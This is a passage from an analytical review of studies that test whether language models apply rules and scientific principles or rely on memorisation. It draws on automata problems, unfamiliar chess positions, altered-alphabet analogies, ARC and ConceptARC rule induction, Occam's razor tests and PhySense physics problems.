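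The models first answered 50 questions about definitions and properties, and got all of them right. They then received 90 construction problems whose solutions are online, and 180 new ones. The researchers wrote 60 of the new problems by hand, often by combining several conditions. They produced the other 120 by generating random automata and using Arden's theorem to calculate a formula for the strings each one accepts. The theorem states that if *R* = *Q* + *RP*, and *P* does not include the empty string, then *R* = *QP*\*. Here "+" means "or", and the star means any number of repetitions, including none. For example, if the only strings that reach a state are the empty string and those made by adding a *b* to a string that already reaches it, then the strings that reach it are *b*\*.

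| Model | Published problems | New problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 84.2% | 20.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.0% | 29.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (reasoning version) | 89.5% | 59.1% |

None of these percentages corresponds to a whole number of problems out of 90 or 180, so it is unclear how many problems each score covers. Telling the models to reason step by step lowered all three scores on the new problems. Asking them to try four different construction methods raised Gemini's score to 54%, but Grok often ran out of time.

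Shelat and colleagues attribute the drop to reliance on memorised solutions. As evidence, they compare two problems that they say require similar reasoning. All three models solved the published problem, in which the automaton must accept strings of *a*'s and *b*'s whose third-to-last symbol is *a*. None solved the new one, in which the fourth-to-last symbol must be *a* and *bb* must not come before any *a*.

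However, the second problem needs a much larger automaton. The smallest automaton for the first problem has eight states, one for each combination of the last three symbols. The smallest for the second has 17, because it has to track the last four symbols and whether *bb* has occurred. The new problems also tend to be difficult, with 41% rated hard. The drop of 30 to 64 points could occur because models can no longer recall the answers, because the automata are larger, or both. Comparing published and new problems that need the same number of states would help separate these effects.

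The models also received up to three hints on problems they had failed. The first hint listed strings that the model's automaton had wrongly accepted or rejected, the second described the type of mistake, and the third gave its exact location. The models eventually corrected all their failures on easy problems, but 39% to 54% of those on hard problems remained after the last hint. They seem to have had trouble keeping a large construction consistent, since fixing one transition can make the automaton mishandle other strings. Ignorance of the definitions can't be the cause, because the models had shown that they knew what an automaton is.

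### Unfamiliar chess positions

In chess, the rules are the same whether or not a player has seen the position before. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, used this to vary familiarity without altering any rule. They prepared three sets of 500 positions:

- **Familiar** positions occur at least 1,000 times in a database of games by strong players.
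- **Nearby** positions come from ten random legal moves by each side, and do not occur in the database.
- **Random** positions have both kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares.

Each model read a position in a standard text notation and had to give the best move. The table shows how often the move was illegal.

| Model | Familiar | Nearby | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3.0% | 21.0% | 65.0% |
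| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0% | 0% | 12.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, reasoning off | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |

The GPT-5 rows use moves written as a start square and a target square, and the other two rows use standard chess notation. Claude's figure is partly a result of the set-up. On 40% of the random positions, it started reasoning in prose, against the instructions, and hit a length limit. Excluding the cut-off answers, its rate is 54.3%.

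The quality of the moves also fell. Pleiss and colleagues measured it in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, by comparing each move with a chess engine's evaluation. Among legal moves, GPT-5 with moderate reasoning lost an average of 9 centipawns in familiar positions, 70 in nearby ones and 186 in random ones. Good moves may be harder to find on a strange board, so the researchers put more weight on the illegal moves, because the procedure for checking whether a move is legal is the same in every position.

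The side to move was in check in 54% of the random positions but only 0.4% of the familiar ones. This affects legality because a player in check must get out of it, which rules out most other moves. GPT-5 with moderate reasoning made illegal moves in 21.9% of the random positions where it was in check and in 0.9% of the other random positions. So when it could reason, it followed the rules almost perfectly on boards unlike any in real games, except when it was in check.

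Checks may not fully explain why models made more illegal moves on random boards than in nearby positions. Seventeen of the nearby positions also involved a check, and GPT-5 with moderate reasoning made a legal move in all of them. If it had failed at the rate it did on random boards, it would have had about a 1.5% chance of doing this. But 17 is a small sample, and the checks on random boards may have been harder to escape. In positions without check, the weaker GPT-4o made illegal moves more often on random boards (51.7%) than on nearby ones (32.7%).

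Pleiss and colleagues suggest that reasoning in current models mainly amplifies memorisation, because reasoning reduced the loss in move quality proportionally less on random boards than on familiar ones. However, moderate reasoning also cut GPT-5's illegal moves on random boards from 65% to about 12%, which would be surprising if the model had only memorised which moves are usual.

### The dispute over altered alphabets

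It can be hard to agree on what such failures mean, as a long-running argument about analogies shows. In one type of letter puzzle, *abc* changes to *abd*, and the solver has to say what *ijk* changes to. Most people answer *ijl*, replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2023), in *Emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, found that GPT-3 did as well as college students or better on these puzzles and several other types of analogy.

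Such puzzles are common online, so critics repeated the test with altered alphabets. If *b* and *u* trade places, for example, the alphabet begins *a u c d* and *b* follows *t*. If *auc* then changes to *aud*, *rst* should change to *rsb* rather than the usual *rsu*. Lewis and Mitchell gave puzzles with altered alphabets to people and to GPT models in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). People continued to do well, but the models' accuracy fell sharply. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked the general ability that people have.

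Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied that the altered puzzles also require a solver to work out each letter's position in an unfamiliar list, which amounts to counting. Language models of the time were bad at counting, regardless of how well they could reason by analogy. When the researchers let GPT-4 write and run code to do the counting, it solved the altered puzzles about as well as people did.

The reply is a good example of removing a suspected obstacle and testing again. A program can look up which letter follows *t*, but the model has to recognise that the puzzle is about the next letter and write code that finds it in the new alphabet. In the terms used earlier, GPT-4 selected the principle and mapped it onto the case, and the computer did part of the deriving. Lewis and Mitchell's result still matters to anyone using a model without such tools, since people managed the whole task unaided.

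### Are people any better?

People also do worse under unfamiliar rules. Most adults would add more slowly and make more mistakes in base 9 than in base 10, even though they understand addition. So if a model does worse when the rules change, that is weak evidence that it lacks the principle.

Wu and colleagues answer that people can adapt, even if they sometimes need more time. This is plausible, but it is a hypothesis, and they did not test people on their tasks. Pleiss and colleagues had no human players either, but they cite an experiment by Reingold and Sheridan in which expert and novice chess players had to detect a double check, with the pieces shown either as the usual symbols or as letters. Letters slowed the players down, but both groups made errors less than 1% of the time with either notation. This fits the idea that people who know a rule become slower but stay accurate. However,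 the experiment changed how the pieces looked, and detecting a double check is much simpler than choosing a legal move. The models also had to reconstruct the board from a line of text, which many people could not do reliably without drawing it.

Lewis and Mitchell's experiment compares people and models more directly because both solved the same puzzles. But people's accuracy can also fall on some tasks. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning* (Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues, 2022) found that both people and models judge arguments less accurately when logic conflicts with common beliefs. For example, an invalid argument can seem valid if its conclusion is believable. On this kind of task, a drop in a model's score when the premises contradict common sense is similar to the drop seen in people.

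A gap between scores on the original and changed tasks is weak evidence unless the tasks take the same number of steps. A solver who gets 1% of steps wrong will complete a five-step task 95% of the time and a fifty-step task only 61% of the time, a 34-point gap that reflects no difference in understanding. A gap is stronger evidence that the solver isn't using the principle when the changed task takes no more steps than the original, when people with enough time do not show the same gap, and when the gap persists after the solver is given a calculator or more room to work.

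The pattern of errors can be more informative than the size of the gap. Slips in base 9 should produce answers such as 80, while reliance on memory should produce 89. Slips should also be about as frequent in base 8 as in base 9, so GPT-4's 59-point difference between the two is stronger evidence of reliance on memory than its lower score in base 9 alone. GPT-5's chess results look more like those of someone who knows the rules but finds them harder to apply. It wrote about five times as much for a random position as for a familiar one, and its moves were still legal almost nine times out of ten.

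## When a model infers a rule from examples, is it the intended rule?

In the base-9 sums and the chess positions, the solver already knew the rules or could read them in the prompt. In a rule-induction task, the solver sees only a few worked examples and has to infer the rule from them. Several rules can fit the same examples, so a solver that has inferred the wrong one may still give the right answer.

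### ARC and Chollet's definition of intelligence

The best-known tasks of this kind come from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some transformation. The solver must work out the transformation and apply it to a new grid, getting every square right. Language models usually receive the grids as digits, with each digit representing one of ten colours.

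In a very simple task, the row 2 2 6 2 2 might become 6, and 1 5 8 might become 5. Most people would guess that the rule is to keep the number in the middle, so they would turn 3 4 9 into 4.

Chollet argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can bring a system to almost any level of skill by building in knowledge or providing enough practice. For example, a chess program that has played millions of games against itself may beat every human player and still be unable to learn draughts from a page of instructions. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given its priors (what it knows at the start) and its experience, and he built ARC around this definition. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) explains that in ARC, the worked examples are the experience and the rule is the skill.

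A fair comparison between people and machines requires similar priors. Chollet tried to limit ARC to knowledge that is nearly innate in people, such as the ideas of objects, number and basic spatial relations. ARC also relies on solvers preferring simple combinations of these ideas to complicated ones. Without that preference, the examples alone would not make "keep the middle square" the correct rule.

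### From ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-3

Until 2024, AI systems scored below 20% on ARC (since renamed ARC-AGI-1), according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). The best entry in that year's competition reached about 54%. On a different set of 100 tasks, a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 then scored 76% at a low reasoning setting and 88% at a high one. People averaged 64% on a somewhat easier public set.

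Chollet called o3's result "a genuine breakthrough". *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked whether the result was evidence of intelligence or a sign that ARC was of limited use for measuring it. Newer models have nearly saturated ARC-AGI-1.

| Version | What the solver gets | What changed | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | A few pairs of grids | | Nearly saturated by 2026 |
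| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | A few pairs of grids | Harder rules, often with several interacting parts | 24% for the best competition entry of 2025 |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | Turn-based games | No instructions, no stated goal and no worked examples | 62.7% or 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 |

The ARC-AGI-2 score is now mainly of historical interest. ARC Prize, which runs the tests, reports that the winning entry cost only $0.20 per task, and competition entries must stay within strict computing limits.

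ARC-AGI-3 changed the task to games that the solver has to explore to find out how they work and what counts as winning (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The score also depends on how many actions the solver needs. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) treats the action count as a measure of learning efficiency, which brings the test closer to Chollet's definition.

#### Two scores for one model

The two scores for GPT-6 Astra come from different harnesses, the software that connects a model to a test. In ARC-AGI-3, the harness gives the model the state of the game, passes the model's move to the game, and controls how much of the earlier play remains available to the model. A language model retains nothing between calls, so it has only the history that the harness supplies.

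ARC Prize reports that Astra scored 62.7% at a cost of about $26,000 with the Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model saves. Astra scored 99.9% for about $19,000 with the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between calls and condenses long conversations.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none". That is 34 points more than it scored in the Standard harness at maximum effort, so memory seems to account for most of the gap. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) describes a similar effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score tripled with the same two kinds of memory support.

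As ARC Prize describes them, neither harness tells the model the rules of a game, so the 99.9% is reasonable evidence of what Astra can work out when it doesn't have to keep rediscovering the same facts. A player who learns that red tiles are deadly and then forgets has still inferred the rule, so her low score would understate her competence.

The 62.7% score is more useful for comparing models from different developers, since they can all use the Standard harness. TNW points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness.

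ARC Prize also found that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, and that it wrote down the games' mechanics as logical rules. This is strong evidence of efficient learning within a game, although action counts don't include what a model learned in training. Completing a level also doesn't show which rule the player inferred. For example, if a level has one red key and one red door, a player who believes that any key opens any door will complete it, and so will a player who believes that the colours must match.

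### The rules behind correct grids

In their study distinguishing performance from competence, Beger and colleagues asked models to state the rule they inferred as well as produce the output grid. They tested o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on ConceptARC, a set of simpler ARC-style tasks built around 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". Each concept has ten tasks with three test grids each, for a total of 480 items. They took the human answers from an earlier study.

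The researchers sorted the rules into three classes. An *intended* rule uses the concept the designers had in mind. An *unintended* rule fits all the examples but relies on something else, and an *incorrect* rule doesn't fit the examples.

In one task, the intended rule is to keep the colour in the middle of a row. o3 gave this rule, but Claude's rule was to find the digits that occur least often and return the second smallest of them, or the only one if there is just one. Claude's rule fitted the examples and also produced the correct test grid. The made-up rows below show how this can happen.

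| Row | Middle square | Claude's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 2 6 2 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 5 8 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 4 9 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 1 8 | 1 | 5 |

Only the last row is diagnostic. It is the second row with colours 1 and 5 swapped, a change that makes no difference to someone looking for the middle square.

Other unintended rules relied on different features. In a task about stacked shapes, Claude identified the bottom shape by picking the colour that filled the smallest share of its bounding box. This rule gave the right answer on all three test grids, so even a full score on that task would not have shown that the rule was unintended.

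The next table compares how often each solver produced the correct grid with how often it stated the intended rule. The models could write and run code. The rule percentages for digits, and the minimum for people, are calculated from the shares that Beger and colleagues report separately for correct and incorrect grids.

| Solver | Input | Correct grid | Intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Digits | 75.6% | 57% |
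| Claude Sonnet 4 | Digits | 55.0% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Digits | 60.4% | 46% |
| o3 | Images | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Images | 6.9% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Images | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| People | Images | 73% | At least 54% |

When the grids were given as digits, o3 produced slightly more correct grids than people did. But about 27% of its correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% for people. o3 got 20 percentage points more grids right than Claude, but the two stated the intended rule equally often. Claude more often found the rule but failed to apply it correctly. About four points of that gap came from answers in the wrong format.

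When given images, all three models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the correct grid. They often misread the size of a grid or the position of an object.

#### How firm is the comparison with people?

About 19% of people's correct grids came with a rule that was missing or too unclear to classify. If all of these grids came from unintended or incorrect rules, the human share would rise from 7% to 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely, but it shows how much the comparison depends on the missing data. The earlier study also collected no rules for people's incorrect grids, so the table gives only a minimum for people.

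People saw colours while the models read digits, and nobody has tested whether people would also use numerical shortcuts if they read digits. Classifying the rules also required judgement. When four graders independently classified 192 rules, pairs of graders agreed 85% of the time (0.70 after correcting for chance). The models were also inconsistent. In three runs on a sample of 48 items, each model's rules stayed in the same class for only about 55% of the items.

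The stated rules matched the grids in over 90% of the cases checked, although this doesn't prove that the rules produced the grids.

All three models date from 2025. Beger and colleagues ran a smaller test on the newer GPT-5.2, replacing the digits in ARC tasks with symbols such as "?" and "&". Over two runs, its accuracy fell from 77–81% to 63–67% on ARC-AGI-1, and from 22–23% to 13–17% on ARC-AGI-2. The model may rely on digits as numbers, or it may find grids of punctuation marks harder to read because they are unusual text. Shuffling the ten digits among the colours would be a cleaner test, since the grids would look just as familiar.

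### Does the rule hold for every input?

A rule that only happens to fit the examples should fail on some new inputs. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) tested for such rules by generating 1,600 new tasks, 100 for each ConceptARC concept. Each task in this set, ConceptARC-100, has three worked examples and ten test inputs.

The best of the eight open-weight reasoning models tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.48% of the inputs. It solved at least one of the ten inputs on 93.21% of the tasks, but all ten on only 23.17%.

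Qwen's 23% would be only about 1% (0.6348¹⁰) if its errors were independent. It would be about 63% if the model either found a task's rule and applied it perfectly or got everything wrong.

The errors therefore cluster in particular tasks, and on some tasks the model seems to have a rule that works throughout. Differences between concepts explain little of this clustering, so most of it must come from differences between tasks about the same concept. Qwen's accuracy ranged from 33% on counting to 83% on finding the centre, but repeating the independence calculation separately for each concept raises the expected share only to about 4%.

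On the remaining 70% of tasks, Qwen solved between one and nine of the ten inputs, averaging just under six. Occasional slips cannot explain so many errors, because a solver with the right rule and a 5% error rate would get all ten inputs right 60% of the time. Qwen may have inferred narrower rules that agree with the intended ones on some inputs, or it may have found the intended rules but struggled to draw the larger grids. Mondorf and colleagues did not grade stated rules, so their scores don't show which explanation is right.

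Faulty tasks could also lower the scores. The researchers checked every task by hand and corrected the 6.2% that were ambiguous or inconsistent. On 69% of the tasks, each of the ten inputs was solved by at least one model. The other 31% had at least one input that no model solved, so some faulty tasks may remain.

#### Operations and concepts inside the model

Mondorf and colleagues also looked at how Qwen represents the tasks internally. They recorded its activity just after it read the third example, and measured how often two tasks with the same label produced more similar activity than two with different labels. In the layer where the grouping was strongest, this happened 73.4% of the time when tasks were labelled by operation (such as recolouring, moving or removing objects) and 64.5% when they were labelled by concept, compared with 50% by chance. The figure for operations fell only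 to 71.6% when the comparison was limited to tasks with similar-looking grids.

For example, the model's activity on a task that recolours objects inside a box tends to be closer to its activity on a task that recolours objects above a line than to its activity on one that removes objects from a box. This suggests that the model has some general representation of recolouring. It may still have the concept of "inside", since the rule for such a task includes both what to change and where. The finding is only a correlation, because the researchers did not alter the activity to see whether the model's answers changed.

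#### Using one rule in five ways

In *PotARCin*, Beger and colleagues tested whether newer models could use the same rule in several ways. For each ARC task, a model had to write a program for the rule, judge whether five new pairs of grids followed it, and invent a pair of its own. It also had to repair a faulty pair and work backwards from an output grid to a possible input.

On 400 public ARC-AGI-1 tasks, five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, produced the correct grid 63% to 89% of the time. They passed all five of the other tests on only 21% to 58% of tasks. Part of this drop comes from requiring five passes at once. But the share of tasks with all five passes was 7 to 19 percentage points higher than it would be if errors were independent, so here too the errors clustered in particular tasks.

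On 50 new tasks, the models passed all five tests 1% to 8% of the time. Beger and colleagues did not measure how often people would pass them, and many people who understand a rule could not write a program for it. The models also mostly ran at low reasoning settings.

The researchers conclude that models often contradict a rule they have correctly formalised. When a model's program was correct but its answer on another test was wrong, the two agreed only 21% of the time on ARC-AGI-1. But low agreement is almost guaranteed here, because a program that captures the intended rule will disagree with any answer that breaks it. Each test also took place in a new conversation, so the model couldn't see its program and had to infer the rule again. It may have inferred a different one, as models in the ConceptARC study often did.

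When judging pairs on the new tasks, the models accepted between 47% and 71% of the faulty pairs that people had made, and a far smaller share of most other kinds. People's mistakes often come from a related but wrong reading of the rule, so the models had most trouble telling the intended rule from similar ones. Some of these pairs may follow another rule that fits the examples, in which case accepting them would be reasonable.

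### Simple rules and narrow rules

If several rules fit the examples, a common recommendation is to choose the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Sun and Saparov (2025), in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, tested whether models do this. They gave models incomplete descriptions of small fictional worlds and asked for hypotheses that would explain a set of observations.

Suppose a model knows that Amy and Bob are rats, that Cal is a squirrel, and that rats and squirrels are rodents. It then learns that all three animals are mammals. The hypothesis "all rodents are mammals" explains everything. So do "all rats are mammals" and "all squirrels are mammals" together, but they are less economical. (The actual test used invented words such as "wumpus", so that models could not rely on what they knew about animals.)

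Sun and Saparov measured this economy with a quality score:

*quality* = (average uses per hypothesis in the model's answer) / (average uses per hypothesis in the simplest answer)

The score is 0 if the answer leaves any observation unexplained. In the example, the single hypothesis about rodents is used three times. The two narrower hypotheses are used twice and once, for an average of 1.5, so their quality is 1.5/3 = 0.5.

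All the models did well when the world was simple and only one fact was missing. With several missing facts and more levels of categories, they often explained every observation without finding the simplest explanation. GPT-5.4 and o3 did better than an older open model, but they also explained the observations more often than they found the simplest explanation. Some answers repeated an observation as its own explanation. Others got a relation backwards, as in "all mammals are cats".

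The simpler hypothesis also covers new cases, so preferring it is more than a matter of taste. If Dot is a hamster and hamsters are rodents, it predicts that Dot is a mammal, while the two narrower hypotheses predict nothing about her. The simpler hypothesis is also riskier, since nobody has observed a hamster. A cautious solver might reasonably prefer the narrower pair but would still lose marks on the test.

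*A2RBench* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studies simplicity in automatically generated tasks. A language model writes one program that applies a rule and another that reverses it. The researchers keep the task only if the second program restores every original input. For example, one rule moves the item at position *i* in a list of 14 to position 3*i*, wrapping around to the start after the end of the list.

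On a subset of the tasks, the best model scored 39.8% and people scored 68.5%. When the researchers replaced familiar symbols with others, GPT-5 fell from 41.3% to 23.6%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell only from 34.2% to 32.5%. However, GPT-5.2 did much worse than the older GPT-5, and the small Qwen3-8B scored exactly 0% on all 1,054 tasks, which suggests that formatting or length limits affected some results.

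The reversal check guarantees that the chosen rule gives one output for each input, but not that the examples identify that rule. Ma and colleagues say the check guarantees a unique solution, yet they acknowledge this limit with an example in which [1, 2] becomes [2, 4] and [3, 4] becomes [6, 8]. The obvious rule is to double both numbers. But a solver could also double the second number and replace the first with the sum of the two original numbers minus one. That rule is also reversible, fits both examples, and gives the same answer for [5, 6]. The two rules differ on [5, 9], which becomes [10, 18] under the first and [13, 18] under the second.

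The researchers therefore had a language model sort the correct answers by the quality of their reasoning. The model classed many as *surface fitting*, with no valid general rule, or as using an *inferior rule* that was needlessly complicated or specific. The reversal check also excludes any rule that loses information, such as keeping only the middle square, so A2RBench cannot include many of the rules found in ARC.

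### Is an unintended rule a mistake?

Since the examples never fully determine the rule, one could argue that a model that infers an unintended rule has reasoned well and merely tends toward different rules than people do. Beger and colleagues partly agree. They describe such rules as mismatched with the abstractions people use, not as incorrect. A model that reads digits also has some reason to treat them as numbers.

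On ConceptARC, when o3 read the grids as digits, its output grid was correct 96% of the time if it stated the intended rule and 55% of the time if it stated an unintended rule that fitted all the examples (calculated from the published shares). The answer key follows the intended rule, so the 55% only measures how often the two rules agree on a new grid. It doesn't measure which rule was more reasonable to infer.

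Rules can also be judged by their simplicity, which is partly independent of what the designers intended. "Keep the middle square" is much shorter than Claude's rule about the second smallest of the least frequent digits, and finding it doesn't require sight, since o3 found it from the same digits. Claude missed a simpler rule that it could have stated, which is a failure of reasoning whatever the designers intended. The rule about stacked shapes is less clear, because a solver that receives only rows of digits may find it simpler to calculate how much of a box a colour fills than to imagine one shape lying beneath another.

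When several rules fit the examples in a puzzle, only the designer's intention makes one better than another, whereas in physics or tax, something outside the examples determines which rule is correct. For example, a model might infer from last year's tax returns that an allowance depends on a client's postcode. If the law bases the allowance on income, the model's rule is wrong however well it fits those returns.

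A tester can learn more by adding an example that rules out the unintended rule, such as 5 1 8 turning into 1. If the solver then switches to the middle square, it had chosen one of several rules that fit the earlier examples and can correct that choice. If it instead keeps the old rule and adds an exception for rows that start with 5, it has not found the principle.

In one experiment, Mondorf and colleagues trained a small network from scratch on ConceptARC-100 and found that more examples helped considerably. With three examples per task, the network solved all ten inputs on only 2% of tasks. With 24, it did so on 58.3%. A language model that reads examples in a prompt may respond differently, because this network learned by training. By Chollet's definition, needing so many examples is a shortcoming even if the network ends up with the intended rule. People solved 73% of the ConceptARC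 items after seeing two to four examples per task.

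## Do models find and apply the scientific principle that solves a problem?

Textbooks state the laws of physics, unlike the rules of a grid puzzle. A tester can therefore check separately whether a model can state a law, select it for a problem, and apply it by mapping it onto the case and deriving the answer.

### Problems with short solutions

Xu and colleagues designed PhySense to test how models select and apply principles. It contains 380 new problems in 19 groups, on subjects from electric fields to quantum physics. Physicists wrote the problems so that an expert who sees the right principle can solve each one with a short argument. Most groups rely on symmetry, and the others rely on a conservation law, on dropping terms too small to matter, or on dimensional analysis, which uses units to narrow down the possible formulas.

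The five-by-five resistor grid, with corners at 0, *V* and *V*/2, is one of these problems. Reflecting it across a diagonal shows that three of the five options are true. The other two put the point one step diagonally in from the 0 corner at *V*/4, and its mirror image at 3*V*/4. The reflection cannot rule these out, because it requires only that the two voltages add up to *V*. The published short solution doesn't mention this gap.

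Solving for all 22 unknown voltages closes the gap, but so does a mixture of symmetry and calculation. The reflection puts the fourth corner at *V*/2, like the third, so the circuit also looks the same when mirrored across the other diagonal. The two symmetries together leave only five different unknowns. Set *V* = 1, and let *a*, *c* and *e* be the voltages one, two and three steps along the edge from the 0 corner. Let *b* be the voltage one step diagonally in, and *d* the voltage one step further from the corner than *b*. Each free point's voltage is the average of its neighbours' voltages, which gives:

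- 3*a* = *b* + *c*
- 2*b* = *a* + *d*
- 3*c* = *a* + *d* + *e*
- 4*d* = *b* + *c* + 1
- 3*e* = *c* + 1

The solution is *b* = 31/94, or about 0.3298, so both doubtful options are false. Xu and colleagues obtained the same value from the full system.

Seven models attempted the problems with three prompts. One prompt contained only the problem, one added a hint about the relevant principle, and one told the model to avoid complex computations and reason from principles. The table gives the average accuracy of six of the models, and the average number of tokens they wrote when given the hint.

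| Model | No hint | Hint | Computation discouraged | Tokens with hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini-high (reasoning) | 35.3% | 35.8% | 32.4% | 6,991 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (reasoning) | 28.4% | 29.5% | 24.7% | 18,220 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 16.3% | 16.6% | 16.8% | 797 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 16.1% | 18.2% | 16.8% | 427 |
| GPT-4.1 | 16.1% | 22.9% | 18.7% | 780 |
| DeepSeek R1 (reasoning) | 8.9% | 11.6% | 10.0% | 8,332 |

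These models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are out of date. They were also low partly because of the scoring. One problem lists 26 points around a uniformly charged square plate and asks where the electric field is equally strong in the *x* and *y* directions. Swapping *x* and *y* leaves the plate unchanged, so the answer includes all seven points with *x* = *y*, and a model gets credit only if it names exactly those seven. A solver who judges each point correctly 95% of the time would get the whole list right only about 26% of the time (0.95²⁶).

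Gemini 2.5 Pro, the seventh model, did much worse than that on this problem. It wrote two double integrals and chose two points. The second point was wrong because it lies directly above the middle of one edge of the plate, where symmetry makes the *x* component zero but not the *y* component.

DeepSeek R1 scored 0% with all three prompts on a group of questions about which substances dissolve in which solvents, while the other five models in the table scored between 25% and 70%. A program extracted the answers from a required format, and R1's consistent zeros suggest that it may have had trouble with that format, so its average may partly reflect formatting rather than physics.

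### What the hints show about selecting and applying

Hints that named the right principle helped the models very little, so thinking of the principle is probably not their only difficulty. Only GPT-4.1's gain of 6.8 points is clearly larger than the two or three points that chance could easily produce on 380 problems. Xu and colleagues suggest that the models may already know when to invoke a principle and mostly go wrong in applying it.

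Scores on some kinds of problem changed more than the averages did, in both directions. With a hint, o4-mini-high's score rose from 15% to 50% on problems about chains of fermions, a type of quantum particle, but fell from 65% to 30% on problems about magnetic fields in two dimensions. Each group probably contains only 20 problems, so some of the change is noise, but a hint may help on one kind of problem and mislead on another.

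The hints may also have been too general to settle the question. One hint was to consider the symmetries of the system, which left models to find those symmetries themselves. In another problem, positive and negative charges form a honeycomb pattern, and the solver has to say where above it the vertical field is zero. A half-turn about a vertical axis midway between two neighbouring opposite charges swaps every positive charge with a negative one. The swap reverses the field, but the turn doesn't change the vertical field on the axis, so that field must be zero. Gemini 2.5 Pro was given the name of the principle in a hint but found no useful symmetry. It said it could not justify an answer and listed eight points anyway.

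More specific hints could locate the difficulty. For the resistor grid, a tester could use these:

| Hint | What the solver still has to do |
|---|---|
| Use symmetry. | Find which symmetries the circuit has |
| Reflect the grid across the diagonal through the *V*/2 corner. | Work out what the reflection does to the voltages |
| The reflection turns every voltage *v* into *V* − *v*. | Conclude that *v* = *V*/2 on the diagonal, and check the other options |

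If a model improves only when told which diagonal to use, it had trouble selecting the symmetry. A model that knows the diagonal but still needs the rule for the voltages had trouble mapping the symmetry onto the circuit.

A model can also be scored as correct when its argument is bad. One problem describes a chain of 100 quantum spins, which behave like tiny magnets, and asks which of three statements about them are true after the chain has evolved for some time. Given a hint about symmetry, GPT-4.1 accepted all three, which matches the answer key. It argued for one of them by claiming that shifting along the chain changes nothing, which is false near the ends. o4-mini-high rejected that statement because the shift is not an exact symmetry, so its answer was scored as wrong.

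Xu and colleagues say that this statement follows from time-reversal symmetry, which neither model considered. That seems doubtful, because reversing time turns the state the chain reaches by evolving forwards into the one it would reach by evolving backwards, and the two are generally different. If the symmetry doesn't apply, o4-mini-high lost credit for a correct answer.

### Does a long solution mean that a model missed the principle?

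PhySense also counts tokens, on the assumption that a solver who uses the principle will need few. Reasoning models typically wrote about 10,000 tokens per problem and other models about 1,000. Xu and colleagues estimate that human physicists need about 100.

Length is a poor measure of whether a model used the principle. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without reasoning wrote the shortest answers in the table, but it solved fewer than a fifth of the problems. DeepSeek R1 and o4-mini-high wrote almost the same amount without a hint (about 8,000 tokens), but their scores differ by a factor of four. A model may also find the symmetry early and then use thousands of tokens to check it by calculation, which is sensible on a problem such as the resistor grid, where the reflection leaves two options open.

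The comparison with people is also uneven, because a reasoning model's count includes its false starts, while a physicist's written solution leaves out whatever she considered before writing. Recording physicists as they think aloud would make the comparison fairer.

A tester could instead enlarge the grid, which makes the calculation longer without changing the argument from symmetry. A grid of 101 by 101 points with the same three corners fixed has 10,198 unknown voltages, but the reflection still gives *V*/2 along the diagonal in one step. As the grid grows, a model that solves the equations should become slower or less accurate, while one that uses the reflection should be hardly affected. A longer response on a larger grid would then be evidence that the model is solving the equations, because the comparison is with the same model's response on a smaller grid.

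### Sorting problems by principle

Card sorting tests whether a model can select the right principle, but not whether it can apply it. In Kortemeyer's trial, GPT-5 Thinking sorted questions from his two exams into 18 groups, none of which contained questions from both exams. He judged whether the groups were too superficial, such as "car problem", or too abstract, such as "energy conservation" used for both mechanics and electricity.

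That standard differs from the usual one, in which experts are said to sort problems by deep structure. Wolf and colleagues give "energy conservation" as an example of deep structure. By that standard, the model's textbook-style headings look less expert.

An ordinary exam can't easily distinguish sorting by topic from sorting by law, because the two often coincide. A better set of cards would cross them:

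| | Conservation of energy | Newton's second law |
|---|---|---|
| Spring | Speed of a block that a spring has launched | Acceleration of a block at a given compression |
| Ramp | Speed at the bottom of a smooth slope | Acceleration down the slope |

Sorting by object gives the two rows, and sorting by law gives the two columns. The instruction would have to require the most direct solution, because a solver can also find the speed on the ramp from the acceleration.

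Kortemeyer also had the model solve the exams. It got 27 of 30 questions right on one and 25 of 30 on the other. Its errors were concentrated in questions that required reading circuit diagrams or drawing light rays with a ruler, and they seem to reflect trouble with images more than trouble choosing a law. When he told the model to act like an undergraduate, its tone became more casual but its method stayed much the same. This fits the view that it used general methods by default, though a few prompts aren't enough to establish how strong that default is.

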